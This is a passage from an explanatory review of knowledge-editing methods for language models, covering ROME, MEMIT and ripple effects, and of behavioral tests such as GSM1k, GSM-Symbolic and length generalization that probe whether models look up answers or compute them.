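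Most such experiments concern facts, because changing facts has a practical use. Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen factual question, for example after a footballer changes teams. Facts complicate the prediction because other facts follow from them. A footballer who moves to a team abroad also gets a new league and probably a new country of residence, and these further changes are called the ripple effects of the edit. A model that stores each fact separately will miss them, while a model that works out the dependent facts from the edited one should get them right.

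### How ROME changes a fact

Meng and colleagues, whose causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers, developed an editing method from that finding, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory W. Making a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris takes three steps:

1. Find a key for the subject. ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and records the vector that W receives at the last token of the name. The average of these vectors is the key, k*.
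2. Find a value that yields the new answer. ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the landmark remains a landmark.
3. Write the new pair into the matrix with a rank-one update, which adds a single term of the kind that makes up an associative memory.

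The update is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that W receives on a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the change smaller along directions that are common among those keys. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*.

The formula also shows what happens to other inputs. If all keys have length 1 and C is the identity matrix, the output for another key k becomes

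Ŵk = Wk + (k·k*)(v* − Wk*)

A key whose dot product with k* is 0.03 gets 3 percent of the change, and one with a dot product of 0.8 gets 80 percent. The edit therefore affects subjects whose vectors at this layer are similar to the Space Needle's, whether or not they are logically related to it.

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes two later methods that extend ROME. MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It collects the keys kᵢ and the required output changes rᵢ, then solves for one update Δ such that Δkᵢ ≈ rᵢ for all of them. AlphaEdit adds the constraint that ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is a sample of keys for facts that should stay the same. It does this by multiplying the update by a projection matrix that removes its effect on those keys.

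The key can still cause side effects, because it includes features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. Before editing, Park and colleagues removed from the keys the directions that 10,000 different subjects had most in common, and the edits then changed fewer unrelated facts.

These methods work well in direct tests. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used ROME to insert 120 false facts into Llama 2 7B, one at a time. The model gave the new answer every time when the question had its original wording, and 81 percent of the time when it was reworded. It kept 91 percent of the unrelated facts tested.

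### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test what else changes. It has six criteria. In their example, the edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
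| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is another sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

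The scores cover only edits that had succeeded directly and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, average scores for methods that change the weights ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Models almost always applied the edit when a question used another name for the subject. But for GPT-2 edited with ROME, accuracy was 27 percent on logical generalization and 38 percent on relation specificity and on each of the two kinds of compositionality. Facts about popular subjects were harder to update consistently. On logical generalization, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 54 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

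Cao and colleagues also tested 120 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. These are their results for Llama 2 7B, in percent:

| Method | New fact itself | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Other names | Other relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 48 | 5 | 2 | 24 | 53 |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 93 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 86 |
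| Changing activations (MEGA) | 82 | 7 | 25 | 64 | 33 |

MEGA is the researchers' own method, which changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone.

Newer methods score higher, partly because they edit related facts along with each target fact. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of ten. AlphaEdit scored 99 percent on the edited facts, 61 percent on logical generalization and 43 percent on questions that require reasoning from the new fact. The researchers' own method scored 96, 72 and 58 percent. Every method in this comparison made the extra edits, so the scores do not measure how far a single edit spreads by itself. Even with those edits, both methods scored lower on indirect questions than on the edited facts.

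### Why an edit can succeed without spreading

The results suggest that an edit changes only the access path that starts from the subject's name. If the model used one representation of Prince's siblings to answer every question about them, changing it should have changed all the answers.

A prompt about "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain the name "Prince". The model may work out that the founder is Prince, but the edit takes effect only if this produces a vector like k* before the edited layer. A prompt about "the profession of Prince's sibling" does contain the name, so the edited layer can supply Carminowe, but a later layer then has to look up Carminowe's profession. The question about Carminowe's own sibling starts from a name whose key the edit did not target, much as in the reversal curse.

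A similar limit appears in masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over several steps. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that edits with one-token answers worked, but edits with longer answers, such as "Inter Miami", often failed. The edits had been computed only for a completely blank answer, but during generation the model also fills in answers that are already partly complete. Including partly filled answers when computing the edit largely fixed the problem.

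Edits may also propagate weakly because the model stored the dependent answer separately. Cohen and colleagues' filter ensures that the model could answer a two-step question before the edit, but not that it used both steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. An edit to the first step would leave such a shortcut intact.

That explanation is incomplete, because it predicts that models would mostly keep giving their old answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, and the models gave the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. The failures probably include some on criteria where the old answer was correct, so these figures understate how often old answers persisted. They still show that ROME does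 more than replace one table entry.

Huang and colleagues found more direct signs that edits spread by similarity. In GPT-J, five editing methods corrupted an average of 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. The damage was greater for facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key, as the ROME formula predicts. Facts that should have changed along with the edited fact did so more often when training had already linked the two in the weights. These are correlations, but they fit earlier work, summarized in *ChainEdit* (2025), that linked useful ripple effects to how similarly two facts change the weights during training.

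### Two-hop questions depend on the edited layer

Questions that chain several facts are among the hardest after an edit, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls as the number of steps rises. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested whether the edited layer matters. In one of their examples, a model has to name the country where the world's tallest building stands. Editing the first fact makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer becomes France. Editing the second fact moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the answer becomes Spain. They used ROME on GPT-J and asked for answers without written reasoning:

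| Layers edited | First fact edited: reworded question, two-hop question | Second fact edited: reworded question, two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5%, 28.3% | 79.7%, 3.9% |
| 20 | 31.7%, 3.3% | 28.1%, 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5%, 23.3% | 91.6%, 39.8% |

After an edit in layer 5 to the first fact, GPT-J answered each of the two single-hop questions correctly more than 90 percent of the time. If it had chained the two answers, it should have gotten about 84 percent of the two-hop questions right (0.925 × 0.908). It got fewer right, though some of the shortfall may reflect GPT-J's general weakness at such questions.

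The effect of the layer is harder to explain that way. On two-hop questions, editing the second fact worked better in layer 20 than in layer 5, although the model recalled the edited fact itself much less often after the layer 20 edit. We would expect this if the model identifies the Burj Khalifa after layer 5, too late for an edit in that layer to help. He and colleagues call this problem "hopping too late".

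To fix this, the researchers wrote the same fact into six layers. When they edited the second fact, this raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 39.8 percent, but the gain may be partly spurious. The right answer, Spain, is also the answer the edit inserted, so a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will score well. The copies did make the model overuse inserted answers, and on another benchmark the share of neighboring facts it preserved fell from 76 to 17 percent. When the researchers edited the first fact, so that the right answer differed from the inserted one, six copies did slightly worse than one.

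### Many edits in a row

Each ROME edit adds another term to the same matrix, so interference should build up as it does in any associative memory. Huang and colleagues requested 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, using facts from a standard benchmark and again including related facts with each request. Afterward, the model gave the new answer for 2 percent of the requests with ROME, 33 percent with MEMIT and 94 percent with AlphaEdit. The constraint in AlphaEdit seems to prevent much of the damage.

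A model can score well on edited facts and still be damaged in other ways. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested a model on questions that the edits had not targeted. It gave the model a passage supporting one of two answers and measured how far the passage moved the model away from its answer from memory. After successive edits, the model became worse at telling good evidence from bad, although its accuracy held up.

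Edits can also disrupt a model's written reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) reports tests on Vision-R1, a model that handles images and text and writes out its reasoning before answering. Fine-tuning and two other methods that train weights reduced the share of outputs with properly structured reasoning to zero. With the new fact placed in the prompt instead, the share was 85.5 percent. Editing a single table entry should not have this effect, so these methods must also have changed something that many answers share.

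### Where tracing locates a fact and where editing works

Editing would be good evidence of where a fact is stored if edits worked best at that location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact with ROME at various layers and compared the edit's success with the strength of the causal tracing effect at the same layer.

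The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects (correlation −0.13). Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet both methods could change them.

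The 94.7 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the main result also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues designed one editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, by adding the same noise to the subject. In that task, tracing explained about 3 percent more of the variation, and choosing a fixed early or middle layer was still the better strategy.

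Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all layers add to the same residual stream. As they put it, "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues also suggest that causal tracing shows where information is present, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the output.

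Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how successful editing can mislead researchers about where a behavior is encoded. Earlier work had found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to encode truthfulness. With the original editing method, changing these heads made the model more truthful than changing 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible change at each location, the random heads worked just as well. Editing a single head was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model for five of the 24 heads they picked at random. The study concerned truthful behavior rather than individual facts, but the same problem could arise for facts.

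Later work partly reconciles the results of tracing and editing. Park and Jo compared edits at several layers and token positions in both diffusion models and ordinary ones. Editing worked best at the last token of the subject's name, as causal tracing suggests, and in early to middle layers that overlapped but did not exactly match those identified by tracing. Tracing seems to be a good guide to the token position and a rough guide to the layer on average, but not to the best layer for a particular fact.

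Cao and colleagues found that after successful edits, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers, while attention and MLP layers both reduced support for the old one. The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and facts given in the prompt, even though ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights. This fits the recall pathway described earlier, in which attention extracts what MLP layers have added. It also means that components the researchers did not edit can express an edited fact.

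### Editing rules and sums

No published study appears to have edited a model's weights to change a single sum, such as making 347 + 285 equal 633, and then checked the other sums. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on activations described earlier. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of units-digit neurons from one sum to another, only that digit tended to change. Switching off the addition neurons that Llama 3.1 8B shares across tasks also damaged its answers about months. In both cases, the effects extended as far as one would expect if the model used a shared procedure, but neither result shows whether a lasting change to the weights would have similar effects.

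In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to edit 200 rules from mathematics and physics. For example, one edit changes the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a + b). Each rule appears as a formula, as a description in words and as a numerical instance, such as √(16 + 9) = 5. If the model used the formula to calculate, changing the formula should change the numerical answers too.

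Earlier work had found that edits often fail to carry over between these forms. Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to investigate why. In GPT-J, restoring activations had the largest effect in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, but in layers 13 to 15 for numerical instances. Three other models showed a similar separation. They therefore made one edit in the early layers for the formula and description, and another in the middle layers for the instance. Averaged over four models, this raised scores for applying the rule to numbers by 14 percentage points over the best earlier method, and scores for consistency across the three forms by 50 points.

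Because the numerical instance gets its own edit, the model could store the new formula and the new numerical answer as two separate facts, so these gains do not show that a procedure was edited. The need for separate edits suggests that reciting a formula and calculating with it depend on different weights. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 but added in another way. A more convincing test would be to edit only the formula, or only one instance, and then ask the model for the geometric mean of many other pairs of numbers.

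*Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on single examples of an inference pattern, such as concluding "not A" from "A implies B" and "not B", then tested it on the same pattern with other subject matter and on other patterns. Larger training steps made the correction carry over to more examples of the same pattern, but also damaged performance on more of the other patterns.

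Lei and colleagues then identified a circuit for each pattern and measured how much the circuits overlapped. The more a pattern's circuit overlapped with that of the edited pattern, the more its accuracy changed. They call this the "Circuit-Interference Law" and describe the relationship as proportional, although their evidence is a correlation. That correlation is still the best available support for the prediction that an edit to shared parts affects whatever depends on them. However, the model could answer only "true", "false" or "undetermined". Training on an example whose answer is "true" may make the model answer "true" more often everywhere, which would change its accuracy on many patterns without changing how it reasons.

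### Fine-tuning compared with stating the fact in the prompt

Stating a new fact in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a useful comparison for methods that edit them. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by more than 10 points with GPT-NeoX, probably because attention can retrieve the new fact wherever it is relevant, whereas an edited weight has an effect only at one layer and for particular keys.

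Cao and colleagues found nearly the opposite for questions that combine facts. With the new fact in its prompt, Llama 2 7B gave the new answer 93 percent of the time when asked for it directly, but it correctly answered only 6 percent of questions in one compositional category and none in the other. The prompt also included worked examples of how to use new facts. These may have taught the model to use the fact only when a question closely matched it, since it applied the fact to other names for the same subject only 5 percent of the time and kept 86 percent of its other answers about the subject. Cohen and colleagues' filter, which kept only questions the model could already answer, may also explain part of the difference. Whether a model reasons from a fact in its prompt therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the prompt presents the fact.

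Fine-tuning did worse than ROME in Cao and colleagues' tests. It taught GPT-2 XL 97 percent of the new facts in their original wording but only 9 percent in other wordings. But this fine-tuning changed a single layer, using a single fact at a time. Training the whole model on many texts that mention the fact could work quite differently, which these experiments did not test.

### What an edit's reach can prove

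An edit that changes one answer and nothing else doesn't prove that the model had looked up that answer. ROME, for example, adds a new association but may not remove whatever produced the old one. Suppose a researcher got a model to answer 633 for 347 + 285 and every other sum stayed right. The model might still compute 632 and then override it, as the small transformers did after they memorized wrong answers to some sums. The edit would show only that the model can store an exception for that input.

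An edit that changes many answers is also ambiguous, because similar keys or general damage can spread a change to answers that share no procedure. Which answers change, and to what, is more informative than how many change. Suppose an edit makes the step for adding 7 and 5 in the units column write 3 instead of 2. Then 347 + 285 should become 633 and 17 + 25 should become 43, while 346 + 285 should stay at 631. General damage would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

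When researchers edit a fact, a change in the answers that depend on it is better evidence than no change. If editing which state Dallas is in also changes the model's answer about the capital of Dallas's state, and unrelated answers stay the same, the model probably used the edited fact to find the capital. If the capital stays the same, the model may have stored that answer separately, or the edit may have been made too early or too late in the network to affect the second lookup. Repeating the edit at several layers could help distinguish these possibilities, as long as the edits don't simply make the model repeat the inserted answer.

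## Tests that change the question: what behavioral evaluations can show

Editing experiments require access to a model's weights, which many developers keep private. But anyone who can query a model can change a question and compare the answers. A behavioral evaluation measures only a model's outputs on a sample of inputs. Those outputs don't directly show whether the model used lookup or computation, but a well-chosen change to the question can affect the two differently.

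### Two models with the same score

Suppose that two models add pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and each gets 91 percent of the million possible sums right. The lookup model has stored the answers to 910,000 sums, scattered at random, and gets the rest wrong. The column model adds column by column, but it loses any carry that has to pass through a column whose digits add up to 9. In 347 + 255, for example, the ones column produces a carry and the tens digits add up to 9, so the model fails to carry into the hundreds and answers 502 instead of 602. It makes this kind of error in 90,000 of the million sums.

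Their scores diverge when the questions change:

| Test | Lookup model | Column model |
|---|---|---|
| New random sums from the same range | 91% | 91% |
| Sums the model got right, with the two numbers swapped | 91% | 100% |
| Sums without carries | 91% | 100% |
| Sums in which a carry has to pass through a 9 | 91% | 0% |
| Sums of two ten-digit numbers | 0% | 65% |

Repeating the original test with any number of new random sums doesn't help distinguish lookup from computation. A drop in score isn't a reliable sign of lookup either, because when every sum has a long carry, the column model fails completely while the lookup model does as well as before. The useful evidence is which changes affect the score, but a researcher has to suspect that carries matter before thinking to isolate them in a test.

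### How much a clean record proves

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million failure-free tests.

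The bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a model has stored a bad response to a phrase that occurs in one prompt in ten million. A million random prompts would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and if the phrase never occurs in the test distribution, no number of tests will reveal it. Stored responses are especially easy to miss because they may not affect the answers to similar prompts. A faulty step in a procedure usually affects many inputs, although it may matter only for rare sums such as 55555 + 44445.

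Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answers 100 out of 100 questions correctly, the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero, but the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent. Fifty versions of one word problem also provide much less information than fifty different problems, because the versions are not independent tests.

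### New questions and leaked ones

A model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions, which is called contamination. The best-studied case is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. Models trained before GSM1k was written could not have stored its answers.

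The largest drop in accuracy on the new problems was 8 percentage points. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even models with large drops solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half, so it can't have relied only on stored answers to whole problems. It may still have relied on heuristics that suit this kind of problem.

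Zhang and colleagues think the leading models probably had small gaps because strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the benchmark. Another possible explanation, which they consider less likely, is that developers kept GSM8K out of the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have kept the benchmark out of the training data for only its largest model.

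These results are now dated. Zhang and colleagues also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it, and it can't be relied on to test them with unseen problems.

The researchers also tested directly for leaked questions. A model that has trained on a text tends to assign it a high probability, so they calculated

score = (1/c) × Σ log p(token | preceding text)

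for the GSM8K test questions, where c is the number of characters. Models with higher scores tended to have larger gaps between the old and new problems, but the correlation was only 0.36.

The exceptions show why this test is weak evidence of lookup. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they gave the questions a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, had one of the largest gaps but gave the questions a fairly low probability. A model can be trained on a question without relying on a stored answer. It can also overfit a benchmark whose questions were not in its training data, for example if its developers trained it on similar problems or released whichever version scored highest.

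### New names and numbers

Writing new problems is expensive, so many researchers change old ones instead. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps. They tested 25 models, which wrote out their solutions. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses, such as a discount on large phone bills, and versions with an irrelevant detail. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

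| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match questions to similar ones from training and imitate the steps, rather than reasoning formally.

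The drop for new names and numbers is less certain than it looks. Gemma's 87 percent on the 100 original questions has a margin of error of more than 6 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov's *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) questions the original statistical analysis, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under that paper's assumptions. Most models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models answered the same 100 questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to score higher on them.

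There is evidence that the original questions were easier. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reanalyzes 20 of the models, allowing each template to have its own difficulty, and finds a significant change in accuracy in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove there was no drop, especially with only 100 templates, but the evidence no longer supports a general claim about language models.

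The same researchers changed the form of the answer to find out what had gone wrong in each of the eight models. When they had Phi-2 write a short program and let a computer run it, the drop disappeared, so Phi-2 probably had trouble with the arithmetic rather than the method. Gemma 2B improved when it first had to list the quantities in the problem. The researchers found an explanation other than imitation of patterns from training for all but two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. These diagnoses are tentative because they rely on behavior alone.

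### Irrelevant details

The largest drops came from adding details that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A heuristic that turns every quantity in a problem into an operation would produce this mistake.

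Alternatively, the models may have assumed the detail was there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant details, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar details for 945 questions. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which details were truly irrelevant. On the 117 questions whose details it judged irrelevant, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

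Model improvements can't explain the result for GPT-4o, because the new study used the same version that was current in 2024. Many of the apparent failures were probably reasonable interpretations of unclear questions. But the filter may also have removed clear questions that confuse language models. When a second model judged the questions, it kept 36 percent instead of 12 percent, though accuracy on those did not fall significantly either. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to excuse, such as leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis.

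Broad conclusions from such tests can become outdated quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that researchers reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models shortly before such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another design keeps the form of the question but changes the rule. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked models questions such as what 59 + 37 is in base 11. The right answer is 95, because 9 + 7 is one eleven and five ones. A model that defaults to base 10 will answer 96.

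A wrong answer might only mean that the model does not understand base 11, so Wu and colleagues included a comprehension check, such as asking for the number after 11A, which is 120. A model that can count in base 11 but can't add in it probably understands the instruction and has trouble applying it. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) describes the models as doing consistently and substantially worse on the altered tasks, even though they understood the instructions. These were 2023 models, so the result doesn't show how well current ones would do.

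Failing this test does not prove that these models had memorized ordinary addition, because a model that adds by a procedure can fail it too. Column addition in base 9 needs its own table of 162 entries, half of which differ from the base 10 entries. For example, 5 + 8 is 14 in base 9 instead of 13. A model with the ordinary digit table built into its weights could add numbers of any length in base 10 and still fail in base 9. The test therefore shows whether a model's method for adding can take the base as an input, which is a stricter requirement than computing the answer.

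### Numbers longer than those in training

Longer numbers leave the rule for addition unchanged, which makes them a cleaner test. In October 2026, Barman and colleagues reported what happened when they trained several models on sums of numbers with up to n digits, then tested them on slightly longer ones. The models had to give the answer directly, without written steps, and every digit had to be right. Accuracy is in percent:

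| Model | Training method | n | Up to n digits | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Ordinary text | 6 | 30.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | Digits in columns | 6 | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary text | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Extra number signals | 15 | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Ordinary text | 20 | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Extra number signals | 20 | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
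| Qwen3 0.6B | Digit position labels | 20 | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie 7B | Ordinary text | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie 7B | Extra number signals | 30 | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

These models cannot have stored the answers to most of the sums they got right, because each trained on only 50,000 examples, a tiny share of all sums of 15-digit numbers. Yet whatever they learned broke down on numbers that were only slightly longer.

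Random errors can't explain such a sharp drop. With extra number signals, Llama correctly answered 97.7 percent of sums with up to 15 digits. If its chance of error were the same in every column, it should still have gotten more than 90 percent right with 17 digits.

The three special methods each give the model structure that ordinary text lacks. With digits in columns, the model receives both numbers with their digits already aligned, and a separate decoder writes the answer starting from the ones digit. The extra number signals add a vector for each number's value to its ordinary representation, and reward the model during training for tracking digits and carries. The position labels, modeled on an earlier method called Abacus, mark each digit's column.

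Barman and colleagues see the collapse as a failure to follow a rule, much as a person who had learned "quus" would fail beyond its cutoff. But at least part of the failure probably came from lining up the digits rather than adding them. In their tests, position labels raised Qwen's accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer from 0 to 34.2 percent, although the labels contain nothing about carrying. The researchers note that longer numbers test alignment and addition at once.

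They tried other remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. Stating the method in the prompt helped Llama 3.1 70B with short and medium lists, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Training other models to track the intermediate results moved the collapse to longer lists without removing it. Stronger versions of these remedies, or access to a calculator, might work better.

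### Easy questions that require consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test of this kind, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some smaller models were much less consistent, and one scored only 18.6 percent.

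We should expect a lower score when a test requires several right answers in a row. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The five best models also solved every family when the test counted the best of four tries, so they seem to have had the necessary abilities but used them unreliably. A model that lacked a stored answer and had no other way to find it would more likely fail every time.

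Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A model that overlooks a mug may still count the others correctly, so inconsistent answers are not by themselves evidence of lookup.

These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong in four tries. This makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but it also makes failures more common than in a random sample of easy questions.

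### Harder questions, slips and faulty execution

A changed question may be harder than the original, as when GSM-Symbolic uses larger numbers. GSM1k controls for difficulty better. Zhang and colleagues matched the new problems to the old ones by the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. So few people can't rule out a small difference in difficulty, but if the new problems had been harder, the leading models should have done worse on them too, unless they were already close to perfect. Swapping the two numbers in a sum is an even simpler control, because it changes the question without making the calculation harder.

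People also make mistakes on easy questions, so an error doesn't show that a model lacks the right method. But not all human mistakes are random slips. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment with everyday problems, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali after Ali faces it and turns right. When the researchers repeated questions that people had gotten wrong, the second answers were moderately consistent with the first.

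Repeating questions can help separate slips from systematic errors in models too. A slip should appear on some tries and close variants but not others, while a missing table entry should make the model fail the same question every time. This only works if the model samples its words with some randomness, because otherwise it will repeat even a slip exactly. But a fixed flaw in a procedure, such as the column model's lost carries, also causes repeated failures, so repetition can show that an error is systematic but not whether it comes from lookup.

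The objection that is hardest to answer from final scores is that a model may choose the right procedure but carry it out badly. Barman and colleagues addressed this by testing the two steps separately. They paired 214 GSM8K problems with variants that have the same structure. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model first had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply the formula it had written to the variant, which is about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts.

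Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the variants directly, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 percent. When they had to write a formula and apply it, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent, a much larger difference than you would expect from their ordinary scores.

The separate scores also show where the errors occurred. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 problems. It then got 181 of the variants right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the numbers were much harder to calculate with. A test of final answers alone could have suggested that the model was no longer able to find the right method for the other problems.

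Conversely, a model can get the right answer without following the procedure it was supposed to use. Barman and colleagues gave models a written rule for adding two numbers one column at a time and asked them to write down every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the intermediate states were correct in only 24 of these. Some of the other 66 may contain minor mistakes in recording the steps, but the model probably found many of the answers in its usual way.

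The model got 39 percent of 35-digit sums right. Its intermediate states show that occasional slips in a sound procedure are at best a partial explanation for the errors. The final scores alone might suggest such slips, because a model that got each block of five columns right 90 percent of the time, independently, would get 48 percent of the sums right (0.9⁷).

The tests that best withstand these objections start from a proposed mechanism and use it to predict which questions a model will get wrong, and how. For example, the formula for carries in *The Shape of Addition* predicts more errors on 55555 + 44444 than on 347 + 285. If errors tracked what people find difficult, the second sum would produce more of them, because only it has any carries. Slips that were equally likely in every column would not cluster where a column's total is close to the threshold for a carry.

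## Reasoning written out in text: small lookups joined into a procedure

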